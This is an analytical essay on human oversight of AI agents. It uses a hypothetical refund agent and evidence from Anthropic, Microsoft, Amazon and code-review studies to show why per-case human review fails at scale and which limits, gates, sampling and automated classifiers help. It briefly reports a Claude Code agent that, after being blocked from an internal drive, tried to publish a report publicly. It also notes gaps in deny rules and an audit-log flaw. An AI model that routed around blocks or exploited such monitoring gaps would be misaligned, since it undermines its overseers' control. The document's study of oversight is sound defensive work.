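The conditions are easier to judge when applied to particular jobs. The retailer might employ a clerk who approves a case every nine seconds, a supervisor who can stop the agent but cannot see the reasons for its decisions, and a manager who sets the refund policy and never looks at a case.

The clerk has causal power over each decision, since she can reverse it before it takes effect, but she lacks the knowledge to use that power well. In nine seconds she can read the agent's conclusion and perhaps the first lines of the customer's message, but she can't open the courier's records and compare the dates. Her self-control is doubtful too, because she must do this 2,500 times a day, and reviewers' attention tends to suffer under such conditions. If her employer also sets her a target for cases cleared, she has a reason to accept whatever the agent proposes.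 Gaube and colleagues mention such targets among the things that undermine oversight. She would still catch errors that anyone can see at a glance, such as a £9,000 refund for a pair of socks, but her control over other errors is nominal.

The supervisor, by contrast, has plenty of power but seems to have no understanding. She needs only enough knowledge to reduce the risk, and for some risks that is very little. If refusals triple overnight, she can stop the agent without knowing why it has changed. She can do much less for customers in the rural district where the courier keeps bad records, because their refusals are too few to make the total look unusual. Even if she suspected a problem, she would have to hold up 10,000 requests to help a few dozen people, which she could do but probably won't. A breakdown of refusals by district, and the power to send one district's cases to a person,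 would give her more control than an explanation of every decision.

Although the manager is furthest from the customers, he could come closest to meaningful control. When he changes the policy, he changes every later decision, and he knows that he will have to answer for it. He can have control without seeing individual cases, because control can lie in an earlier decision. But he may not know whether the agent does what he intended. When he extended the returns period and nobody updated the agent, it kept applying the old rule. It no longer tracked his reasons, and he had no way of noticing. Without test results and regular figures on complaints, he is like the commander who accepts responsibility for a weapon he overestimates. If he received this information and understood it, he could meet the tracing condition without reading a single request.

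### The moral crumple zone

When a refund goes wrong, however, the clerk's name is on the record. If the agent gets 1% of its decisions wrong and she misses the errors, she approves about 25 wrong decisions a day. An auditor who checks those cases will find her approval on every one, and the company may well retrain her without giving her more than nine seconds a case.

The researcher M. C. Elish named this pattern the "moral crumple zone" in 2019. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Gaube and colleagues cite her work in warning that overseers can become scapegoats for the failures of designers and organisations. They see a particular danger in poorly designed oversight, which can make people responsible for preventing harm without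 giving them the means to do so. In the Moffatt case, Air Canada blamed the machine instead of a junior employee. Blaming either one draws attention away from the people who chose the system and decided how it would be used.

The conditions offer a fairer test of blame, which is whether the person could have known about the error and acted on it. The clerk is not morally responsible, by that test, for a mistake she had no time to find. Some evidence suggests that overseers judge themselves in a similar way. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. The experiment concerns how overseers judge themselves, whereas a moral crumple zone depends on the judgment of employers, courts and the public, who may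 see only a signature. The result also points to a practical danger, because a clerk who correctly believes that she controls very little has less reason to stay alert for the errors she could catch.

A person who lacks control in the moment may still be responsible for what happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the systems that steer airliners away from a collision in a split second. A pilot who relies on such a system should check beforehand, or have others check, that it will leave him able to do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and did not, he may be responsible for an accident he was powerless to stop. Similarly, a clerk who knows that nine seconds are too few has some duty to report it. How much we can fairly expect of her depends on how much reporting would harm her and whether anyone would act on the report. Once she has reported the problem, responsibility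 for later errors lies mainly with whoever keeps her at the same pace.

### Whether organisations can meet the conditions

People in a large organisation might object that none of them could meet all these requirements. Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can assess all of this just because official procedures tell them to. A manager whose company uses forty AI products from a dozen suppliers has a similar difficulty, though the stakes of each decision are lower.

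Tracing requires one person who is in a position to understand what the system can do, but she does not have to understand its code. If even that is too much, the organisation can narrow the system's task. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful control on roads without cyclists. The retailer could let its agent decide only the requests for which the courier's record is complete. It would save less money, but that seems reasonable when nobody in the company understands the system well. Narrowing the task will not always be enough. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI agents interact, and that such systems may need limits built in before deployment.

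Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague, because a factory robot and a hiring tool call for different levels of knowledge. They also do not try to settle how much effectiveness is enough. This leniency means a company can nearly always claim that its overseers know enough. That problem seems more serious than the complaint that the conditions are too hard to meet.

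Another objection is that a group can have control even if no member has all of it. No one on a ship can navigate, run the engines and keep watch at once, but the crew controls the ship. Gaube and colleagues think that effective oversight may often have to be spread across people, levels and organisations. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility if each meets the conditions. For simplicity, they leave out responsibility held by a group as such, but they say their definition could be adapted to include it. Tracing is the strictest of these accounts, because it requires one person to both understand the system and be aware of her own responsibility.

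The objection is right about preventing harm. If the clerk notices something odd, the supervisor pauses the agent and an engineer at the software firm repairs it, they have done together what none could do alone. But this works only if each passes the warning to the next. In Robodebt, the departmental lawyers' early warning about averaging did not make it into the Cabinet proposal. The government as a whole had the knowledge and power to prevent the debts, but it did not control the scheme in any useful sense. Members of a group may also each assume that somebody else is watching. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers. A group with shared control therefore still needs someone who knows how its parts fit together and accepts responsibility for the result. Such a coordinator could satisfy the tracing condition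 without being able to do everyone else's job.

Another criticism is that a law can guarantee people the chance to intervene but not the competence to do it well. Xie and Cullen (2025) argue in *Beyond Procedural Compliance* that current rules assume people can already oversee AI and provide no way for them to develop that ability. They propose teaching it at every level of education but have not yet tested whether this improves oversight. The criticism overlooks Article 26(2) of the AI Act, which requires overseers of high-risk systems to have competence and training. But lawmakers recently weakened Article 4, a separate and more general provision that originally obliged all developers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. In 2026 the European Union reduced this to a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, partly because the stricter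 version was a burden on smaller firms.

Laws can do more about competence than the objection suggests. States already license drivers and pilots, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose new training and licences for users of automated cars. A licence shows that someone was competent when tested, but it cannot keep her attentive years later or stop her skills from fading if the system does most of the work. Good intentions are even harder to secure by law. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop an ill-intentioned overseer, though motivating and satisfying work could make suitable intentions more likely.

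The objection also depends on the law being able to secure at least the chance to intervene, and even that is doubtful. A regulator can check that the refund agent has a stop button and that the supervisor has permission to press it. But if pressing it would delay 10,000 customers and she would have to explain why to her superiors, she may not press it when it is needed, and the company will still have complied with the requirement to provide a stop button.

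## Why people checking each output miss more as volume grows

The refund clerk has nine seconds a case because the retailer increased its requests a hundredfold without hiring anyone. Suppose a proper check takes three minutes, enough to read the customer's message, open the courier's record and compare the dates with the refund policy. The trial's 100 requests a day then take five hours to check, which one reviewer can manage. At 10,000 requests a day, the same checks would take 500 hours. The four reviewers have a combined 24 hours a day, so the retailer would need 84 reviewers.

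If the four reviewers still spent three minutes on each request, they would finish 480 a day and the queue would grow by 9,520 a day. After five days it would hold 47,600 requests, about 99 days' work for the team. Long before that, a manager would tell them to speed up or let the agent pay without their review.

Finding each error takes the same amount of time as volume grows, but the total checking time increases. If 1% of decisions are wrong and each takes three minutes to check, a reviewer who never misses an error still has to read about 100 cases, or five hours' work, for every error she finds. Companies mostly buy agents to avoid this kind of work. If an employee would need five minutes to decide a refund from scratch, spending three minutes checking the agent's decision uses up 60% of the time the agent saved.

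As volume grows, reviewers go faster and skip steps, so they miss the errors that only those steps would reveal, however hard they concentrate. More staff would solve that problem, but research on attention suggests that even a fully staffed team would miss many errors.

### Automation bias, rare errors and approval fatigue

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed studies of people working with automated systems and decision aids. Researchers had usually treated complacency and automation bias as separate problems, but the review explained both by how people divide their attention. Complacency means watching an automated system less closely than one should, and it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. A clerk who checks an AI agent's refund decisions and also answers customers' emails will tend to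 favour the emails, because they stay unanswered until she replies, whereas the agent decides the refunds whether or not she looks.

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to do too little or do the wrong thing. If the agent fails to flag a suspicious claim, she may pay it because nothing alerted her. If the agent proposes "refused: parcel delivered", she may confirm the refusal even though the customer has attached the courier's apology for losing the parcel. Experts show this bias too. It also persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the output, according to research reviewed in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021).

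The rarity of errors makes this worse. A clerk who approved every decision without reading it would be right 99% of the time. About 25 wrong decisions reach her each day, or roughly one every 14 minutes. She usually doesn't find out when she misses one, because the customer complains to somebody else weeks later, if at all, so she comes to believe that looking closely is pointless.

A more accurate agent would make her job harder. If the software firm cut the error rate to 0.01%, the team would see one error a day, and each reviewer one every four days. Customers would still be much better off. Even if nobody caught that daily error, fewer errors would reach customers than when the agent made 100 a day, unless the reviewers had been catching at least 99 of them. But the retailer could no longer count on its reviewers to stop the rare mistake that does serious damage.

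Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many requests for approval, and it can happen even when nobody is rushing. *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* (The Next Web, June 2026) reports on an interview in which Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, described the problem to the technology site The Register. He compared people who approve an AI agent's actions with emergency room nurses. On her first day a nurse responds to every alarm, but after weeks of false alarms her discipline slips, and eventually she misses a real emergency. Reviewers of agents start well, he said, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He calls the underlying process "normalization of deviance", in which people take shortcuts, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcuts become normal. The article gives no figures from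 him for how quickly reviewers decline.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Under manual approval, the agent stops before an action and the user clicks to allow or refuse it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes an experiment on how well users make these decisions.

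A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour counted. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

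The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Early in a session they refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more earlier prompts only about 5%. Anthropic also put the same commands through an automated check, a classifier that judges each action before the agent takes it. The check blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and did equally well in long and short sessions. The totals that Anthropic published are enough to work out how often the testers and the check agreed:

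| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed, about 5%, although companies often hope that a person will catch what the machine misses. Perhaps some of these commands looked harmless to everybody. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check also caught. Adding human review after the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

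Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these figures to justify making the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a file was deleted. A developer protecting her employer's database might check more carefully. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether people grow more careful after they learn of a mistake. The fall from 17% to 5% is also less certain than the overall figure, because testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers got that far or whether it placed the command at random.

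The testers should have found the command easier to catch than most errors because it was clearly dangerous, whereas a wrong refund decision usually looks like a right one. They also knew they were being evaluated, which gave them a reason to concentrate. Even if working developers caught dangerous commands at three times the rate Anthropic found, they would approve more than half of them.

Anthropic's records of ordinary use are weaker evidence of the same problem. Users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic suspects that many of them click by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands that a perfect reviewer would also approve. Similarly, a refund clerk who made no mistakes would approve 99% of her agent's decisions, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show whether she is checking them.

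Users behave differently when Claude presents a plan for a piece of work, rejecting 39% of the plans they see. Some of this gap must arise because a plan gives people more to disagree with, and they may dislike a plan even if it is safe. Plans presumably also come up less often. Still, users of the same product seem to push back when the question is large enough to have an opinion about.

By June 2026, 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. An employer whose policy said developers approve every command would have been wrong about those sessions.

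### Code review at a company that doubled its output

A company's records can show what reviewers do over months as their load rises, but not how many errors they miss. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal to use AI to double engineers' output within twelve months, measured in pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

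The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. By then its developers were producing 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer's load had about doubled.

| | Earlier level | Level by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
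| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention and to have approved most of the extra pull requests without close review. However, comment counts don't measure attention directly, since a reviewer may study a change closely and find nothing to say.

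Changes that a human reviewer commented on took longer to merge. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of them took 63 hours or more from first edit to merge. That threshold rose to about 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 in 2026. Delays across all pull requests came back down in 2026 because the company let more changes skip human review, without making the reviews faster.

By the usual measures, quality held up. The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed roughly flat, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The merge rate could stay flat even if review weakened, because lenient reviewers let more through. Reversals depend on somebody noticing a fault, and their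 share can fall just because the total grows. With heavy AI use, reversals per developer rose about 1.4 times, while pull requests rose 1.8 times. Neither merge rates nor reversals cover service failures, undiscovered defects or code that will be hard to maintain later.

The study does not rule out that the comments reviewers stopped writing had never prevented much, or that the automated reviewers may have made up for them. If the retailer's reviewers sped up and complaints stayed level, it would be similarly unclear whether the faster review did harm, because customers who give up do not complain.

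Overload seems to explain the thinner review better than blind trust in AI does. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, AI-written ones were as likely as the others to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that pull requests from four of five AI agents received more comments than those from human developers, although agents' requests merged faster on average.

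Elsewhere, review has declined less evenly, and it seems to have suffered most where people have automated the most. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and reports a steady review rate of about 80% for code without traceable AI use. The rate for AI-assisted code was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap. The exception was a group it labels "fleet operators", whose review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% counting only repositories that stayed active throughout.

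Some of the decline may come from teams sensibly saving review for riskier changes. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the typical project almost never merged a change without review. Projects that did merge unreviewed changes skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes, which suggests that they chose by risk. A team that chooses this way still controls its code better than one whose reviewers approve everything without reading it carefully.

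### When a required reviewer makes a bad system look safe

Green disputes that a reviewer who misses most errors is better than none. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and found that they rarely cite evidence that people can do the job. He thinks the research mostly suggests that people can't, and that requiring oversight then does damage because it reassures everyone else.

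In some of Green's examples, people trusted a system too much. London police judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode risk scores, but frequently to detain defendants the algorithm had recommended for release, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explaining an algorithm's output is a popular remedy, but in the experiments Green cites, it did not help people use the predictions better and sometimes made them trust wrong advice more.

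Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision that allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score of a defendant's risk, in sentencing. The court worried about the score's errors and biases, so it required a written list of concerns to accompany the score and relied on judges to use their discretion. In Green's view, this eased the court's worries but left the score as unreliable as before. If the court couldn't have relied on judges, it would have had to decide whether the score was good enough to use in sentencing at all. A director at the retailer might make the same mistake if she relies on a clerk to confirm each refund and so approves an agent she would never trust alone.

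Having staff review each output also lets an organisation promote its algorithm while playing down the algorithm's influence on decisions. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then answered public concern by calling it only a "second opinion" that staff must review. If something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on those staff, as in the moral crumple zone. According to The Next Web, IBM has warned that putting a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering".

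Green's case is strongest for predictions. A judge cannot check today whether a defendant will commit a crime next year, so she can hardly tell a good score from a bad one. A refund clerk with enough time can find out whether the courier lost the parcel. Her failures are due more to having only nine seconds than to the limits of human judgment, and the retailer could fix some of them. But Green's demand still applies to the retailer. Anyone who defends a system by pointing to its human reviewers should have evidence that they improve its decisions. He would require government agencies to publish that evidence and their reasons for using the algorithm, and to get public approval before adopting it. He does not want them to drop the reviewers and let the algorithm decide alone.

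Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, the logs record on whose behalf it acted, and the person who deployed it is accountable for what it does, even if nobody approved that step. Identifying that person doesn't stop a bad action, so Amazon also limits what each agent may do. Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSouza, has described a similar shift in cybersecurity, from people in the loop to people overseeing AI systems. Both companies sell AI agents and stand to gain if customers accept fewer approvals.

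Still, Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted software changes after a series of incidents linked to such changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer followed bad advice an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The extra reviews don't necessarily contradict Brandwine. A senior engineer who knows the system and has time to read a change can review it more carefully than someone clicking through a fiftieth prompt, but she would lose that time if the company sent her fifty changes a day.

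### Better conditions for reviewers, and where case-by-case review pays

The evidence that better conditions improve review is weaker than the evidence that review fails. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes four workshops in which groups of three people, from computer science or psychology, checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of answer that the system graded badly, or focusing on borderline cases. They also wanted a clear idea of their task, some insight into how the system graded, work that made a difference, and colleagues to consult. The researchers used these wishes to give advice on the design of screens and jobs, but did not test whether people catch more errors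 under such conditions.

For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Like Sterz and colleagues, they conclude that an overseer needs knowledge and control, and they stress that she must be able to act before a small divergence becomes a serious failure. They argue that the firms that build and deploy agents should share responsibility for this instead of leaving it to the user.

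Giving reviewers authority to disagree can also help, despite the example of the judges. Green acknowledges that in an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Breaks might help too, if fatigue caused the decline in Anthropic's experiment. Reviewers who always worked as well as the testers did early in a session would catch about three times as many dangerous commands as testers who had answered 50 prompts, but they would still miss 83% of those commands.

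Better tools also reduce the hours needed. If a well-designed screen cut a proper refund check from three minutes to one, checking 10,000 requests a day would take 167 hours, which is work for 28 reviewers. That is a third of the original number but still seven times as many as the retailer has.

Whether to pay for such checks depends on the case. In purely financial terms, reviewing a decision is worthwhile if

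*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the decision is wrong, *d* the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer catches, *L* the loss that she prevents by catching one, and *c* the cost of the review. Assume that a reviewer costs the retailer £20 an hour, so that three minutes cost £1, and that she catches half of the errors. With 1% of decisions wrong, the review pays for itself only if an average error would cost more than £200. Most refunds are smaller than that. For a payment of £2,000 the same three minutes are a bargain.

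The formula shows why the quality of review matters. If fatigue cuts the reviewer's catch rate from 50% to 5%, the loss at stake has to be ten times as large, £2,000, to justify spending the same £1 on review. *L* also has to include harm to the customer, because a wrong refusal may cost the retailer nothing but cost her the rent money. For irreversible decisions, such as deleting the only copy of a database, *L* may be so large that even a mediocre reviewer is worth having. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, although its automated check did far better than people in its own experiment.

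Reviewing every case also makes sense at the start, because the retailer needs to learn which requests the agent gets wrong before sending it a hundred times as many. By the formula alone, the review is a poor use of time, since in the trial it takes five hours a day and corrects at most about one refund. Code review has a similar benefit, because colleagues learn how the product works by reading each other's changes.

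He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. The retailer could apply this to refunds by having its reviewers check only payments above £200. If 3% of requests were that large, the team would have 300 cases a day, and spending three minutes on each would take 15 of its 24 hours. The other 9,700 decisions would take effect without human approval.

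## Overseeing many decisions through limits, samples and automated checks

The retailer still has ways to control the 9,700 decisions a day that take effect without human approval. It can restrict what the agent can do, have the agent hand unusual cases to people, read a sample of decisions afterwards, and use a second program to check each decision before it takes effect. Each method catches some errors and misses others, and they all draw on the same 24 hours of reviewers' time.

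### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues divide human oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, people watch the system as it works and can stop or override a single output before it does harm. In systemic oversight, people monitor patterns across many cases to change the system, for instance by retraining the model, redesigning the task or reorganising staff. This often relies on figures gathered over days or weeks and protects future cases more than the current one. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might use patients' reports to require that a model be retrained.

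One of their examples is software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist who sees that it has missed a bleed can correct that patient's report. She can't tell from one scan whether the software often misses such bleeds, and she couldn't retrain it if it did, so she reports the error. A clinical safety officer compares her report with trends across many patients. A committee may then restrict the software to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead may suspend it for the affected conditions and inform the vendor. The general rule is that an overseer who detects a risk she can't reduce herself warns a layer that can. The layers are roles, so one person can fill more than one.

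At the retailer, a clerk may notice that the courier recorded a delivery an hour before the van arrived, and pay that customer. The supervisor can look for other refusals based on the same courier's scans and have a person handle that courier's cases from then on. The company's compliance officer can decide whether the refusals broke consumer law and insist on a correction even if the supervisor thinks it too expensive. If the clerk can't pass on the warning, she will keep correcting the same mistake, much as Australia's tribunal kept rejecting income averaging one case at a time.

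Each additional case adds to the work of real-time oversight, so a company that makes 10,000 decisions a day has to leave much of that oversight to software and have its people spend more of their time looking for patterns across decisions.

### Limits on data, tools and spending

A limit makes an action impossible, so nobody has to notice it in time to stop it. The retailer can first give its agent only the data it needs, which is the customer's message, the order, the delivery record and the refund policy, and block access to card numbers and other customers' orders. It can then restrict the agent's tools so that the agent can return money to the card used for the order but can't redirect a payment, edit an order or delete a record.

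If the agent needs approval to refund more than £200, it cannot mistakenly refund £9,000 on its own. But an agent that wrongly paid the maximum on all 9,700 remaining requests would still cost the retailer £1.94 million in a day. The company therefore also needs a daily limit on total refunds, set a little above what it normally refunds in a day.

These limits should be enforced outside the agent. An agent instructed not to make payments above £200 will probably comply, but it may misapply the instruction, or a customer may talk it into an exception. If the payment system rejects larger sums, the limit holds whatever the agent decides. Anthropic draws a similar distinction in its documentation for Claude Code. A user can tell the agent in conversation not to publish her code, and an automated check will then block attempts to do so. But the instruction can be lost when the software condenses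 a long conversation, so Anthropic advises users who want a hard guarantee to add a "deny rule", which applies in every mode. Even deny rules can have gaps, because they match commands as written, and one optional setting lets the agent run commands in forms the rules don't cover. A block on money leaving the account is harder to get around because it doesn't depend on how a command is worded.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes tools for overseeing many agents at once. Each agent gets its own verifiable identity, and a policy defines which tools and data it may use, which actions it may take, and under what conditions. Administrators can block an agent or revoke its permissions.

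Limits make an agent less useful, and somebody has to maintain them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes running the agent in an isolated environment as safe but laborious, because users have to configure each new capability. Limits also work only against harms that somebody foresaw, and a company is likely to foresee its own losses first. A cap on payments doesn't help a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses £40, so the retailer would have to limit refusals too, for example by preventing the agent from refusing anyone who has sent evidence that the parcel is lost and passing those cases to a person.

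### Approval gates and escalation rules

An approval gate requires a person's approval before the agent can take a particular kind of action. Reserving gates for severe or irreversible actions keeps the number of requests low, which should help reduce approval fatigue.

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is a product that applies this idea. Cowork is an AI agent in Microsoft 365 that has been generally available since June 2026. Users describe office tasks in ordinary language, such as sending emails or arranging meetings, and Cowork carries them out. According to Microsoft, it can access only what its user could already access. It needs the user's explicit approval before it sends or modifies content, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions.

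Before it sends an email, posts a message or modifies a file, Cowork opens a dialogue with a button that names the action, such as "Send". For some actions, including sending emails, the dialogue includes a preview of the content. For medium- and high-risk actions, it also shows Microsoft's label for the level of risk.

This gate covers more actions than one limited to severe or irreversible actions. It applies to sending an email, which the sender can't reliably take back, but also to changing a file, which a user can often undo. The broader rule is easier to apply because software can detect that an action sends an email much more reliably than it can predict whether the user will regret sending it. It also produces more approval requests. Users can reduce these by choosing "Don't ask again", which skips approval for similar actions in the same conversation. A careless choice therefore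 affects only that conversation, but a later email in it could still go out with the wrong attachment.

Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* tells users that they are responsible for what the agent does on their behalf, and that it can misinterpret instructions or be deceived. Holding users responsible seems fair when the preview shows the wrong recipient and the user clicks "Send" anyway, but it is much less fair when the preview could not have revealed the error. The user would then be in the position of the refund clerk whose name is on the record.

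The time a gate takes depends on how many actions it covers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, the retailer would have 80 cases a day, or four hours' work. But about half of the actions in the study were software engineering, and Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify them. A refund is also hard to recover once paid, while the retailer can reverse a refusal if the customer complains. So a gate only for irreversible actions would stop most payments and let through every refusal, including refusals to customers who don't know how to complain or who need the money this week.

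Under an escalation rule, the agent passes a case to someone with more authority or expertise. The rule needs a trigger, a recipient, a deadline and a default. The retailer's agent might hand over any case where the courier's record contradicts the customer's evidence or the customer is writing for the third time. A named team would have one working day to answer, and if it missed that deadline, the retailer would pay claims below £50. Without a default, an unanswered case becomes a refusal that nobody decided on. The agent also has to send the relevant records and the reason for the handover.

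A company can also let the agent judge when it needs help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic calls these stops an important kind of oversight, but warns that they may not come at the right moments. The retailer's agent would have no reason to ask about a delivery scan that looks normal, so it needs fixed triggers as well. Product design can discourage questions too. By late November 2026, Anthropic's documentation said Claude Code's default mode nudged the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions depend on them.

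### What a random sample can find

Reviewing a sample of decisions comes too late to prevent errors, but it can show a company how often they occur and what they have in common. Suppose the four reviewers spend all their time on it. At three minutes a case, they can read 480 of the day's 10,000 decisions, or 4.8%. If the agent gets 1% wrong, the sample will contain about five of the day's 100 errors. If the reviewers recognise 60% of the errors they see, they will spot about three, and the other 97 will go uncorrected.

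Sampling is much better as a warning. For each case a reviewer reads, there is a 0.6% chance that it is an error and she recognises it (1% × 60%). The chance of finding none in 480 cases is 0.994^480, or about 6%, so the team has a 94% chance of spotting at least one error each day and a 78% chance of spotting two or more. A second error helps because reviewers can compare the two. One wrong refusal may look like bad luck, but two that rest on the same courier's scans suggest a common cause.

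Reviewers can also use the sample to detect that the agent is getting worse. At an error rate of 1%, they would spot about 20 errors in a seven-day week. If the rate doubled, they would spot about 40, an increase that would very rarely happen by chance.

Rare faults are a different matter:

| How common the fault is | Times it occurs a day | Chance of spotting it in a day | Chance of spotting it in 30 days |
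|---|---|---|---|
| 1 case in 100 | 100 | 94% | almost 100% |
| 1 case in 1,000 | 10 | 25% | over 99.9% |
| 1 case in 10,000 | 1 | 3% | 58% |

A fault that affects one case in 10,000 would occur about 35 times, on average, before the reviewers first spotted it. That may be tolerable if each occurrence costs a customer £10. If the fault is a mistaken payment of £9,000, the retailer would have lost about £315,000 by then. A cap on payments would have stopped the first one, so rare, severe faults need limits rather than samples.

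These figures apply if the sample is random and errors are independent. For a random sample, software has to pick the cases, and reviewers mustn't replace a difficult case with an easy one. The records must also be complete, which is not always true. Outside researchers found a way to make Microsoft's Copilot access files without leaving an entry in the central audit log, so a sample drawn from that log could not have included those accesses. Microsoft searched more than 90 million records from a separate logging system, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed it.

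Errors at the retailer will often not be independent, because one cause can produce many at once. This can make a sample more effective. If nobody updates the agent after a policy change, and it wrongly refuses 500 customers in a day, the reviewers should spot about 14 of those errors. But the errors that reviewers fail to recognise may also share a cause. They might spot nearly every miscalculated refund but miss every refusal based on a false delivery scan, because the scan looks genuine on their screens. They could still recognise 60% of the errors in the sample on average, but they would never find the courier's errors, however many decisions they read.

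A random sample can also miss problems that affect a small group. Suppose the rural district with bad delivery records sends 50 requests a day and the agent wrongly refuses ten. The sample would include one of those refusals about every two days. If the reviewers set aside 25 of their 480 cases for the district, they would see five of the wrong refusals a day and recognise about three as mistakes. They need evidence that they should look there, such as a breakdown of refusals by district, and they should keep the rest of the sample random in case the next problem is somewhere else.

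The team couldn't read 480 sampled cases a day, because it also has to review the 300 payments above £200, which takes 15 hours. If the agent escalates another 60 cases, reviewing them takes three hours and leaves six for 120 sampled cases. The chance of spotting an error in a day then falls to about 51%, though over a week the team would still have a 96% chance of spotting at least two. The team would therefore get similar warnings from a smaller sample, but later, and with about 100 errors a day, each week of delay affects about 700 customers.

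### Automated first review: Claude Code's auto mode

An automated check can examine every decision before it takes effect, so that people review only those it flags. Fixed rules are enough to catch some errors, such as a refund larger than the price of the order. For checks that require judgment, companies have begun to use a second AI model.

Claude Code's auto mode works this way. It first appeared as an option and is now the built-in default for interactive sessions on every plan. As Anthropic's documentation explains, each action goes through three steps, with some exceptions:

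1. If the action matches a rule that the user or her employer has set, the rule decides whether it goes ahead, stops or needs her approval. Auto mode ignores permissions so broad that they would allow almost any command.
2. If the agent is only reading, or is editing files in its working folder, the action goes ahead.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the second model, the classifier. This includes most typed commands and anything that uses the network.

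By default, the classifier blocks actions that could permanently destroy data, send sensitive information outside or change a live product. It also blocks attempts to disable safety checks. In one case inside Anthropic, the agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked the upload and the user was asked what to do next.

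A user can approve a blocked action, but she has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. Permission to "clean up" old versions of a project does not cover deleting the copies her colleagues use.

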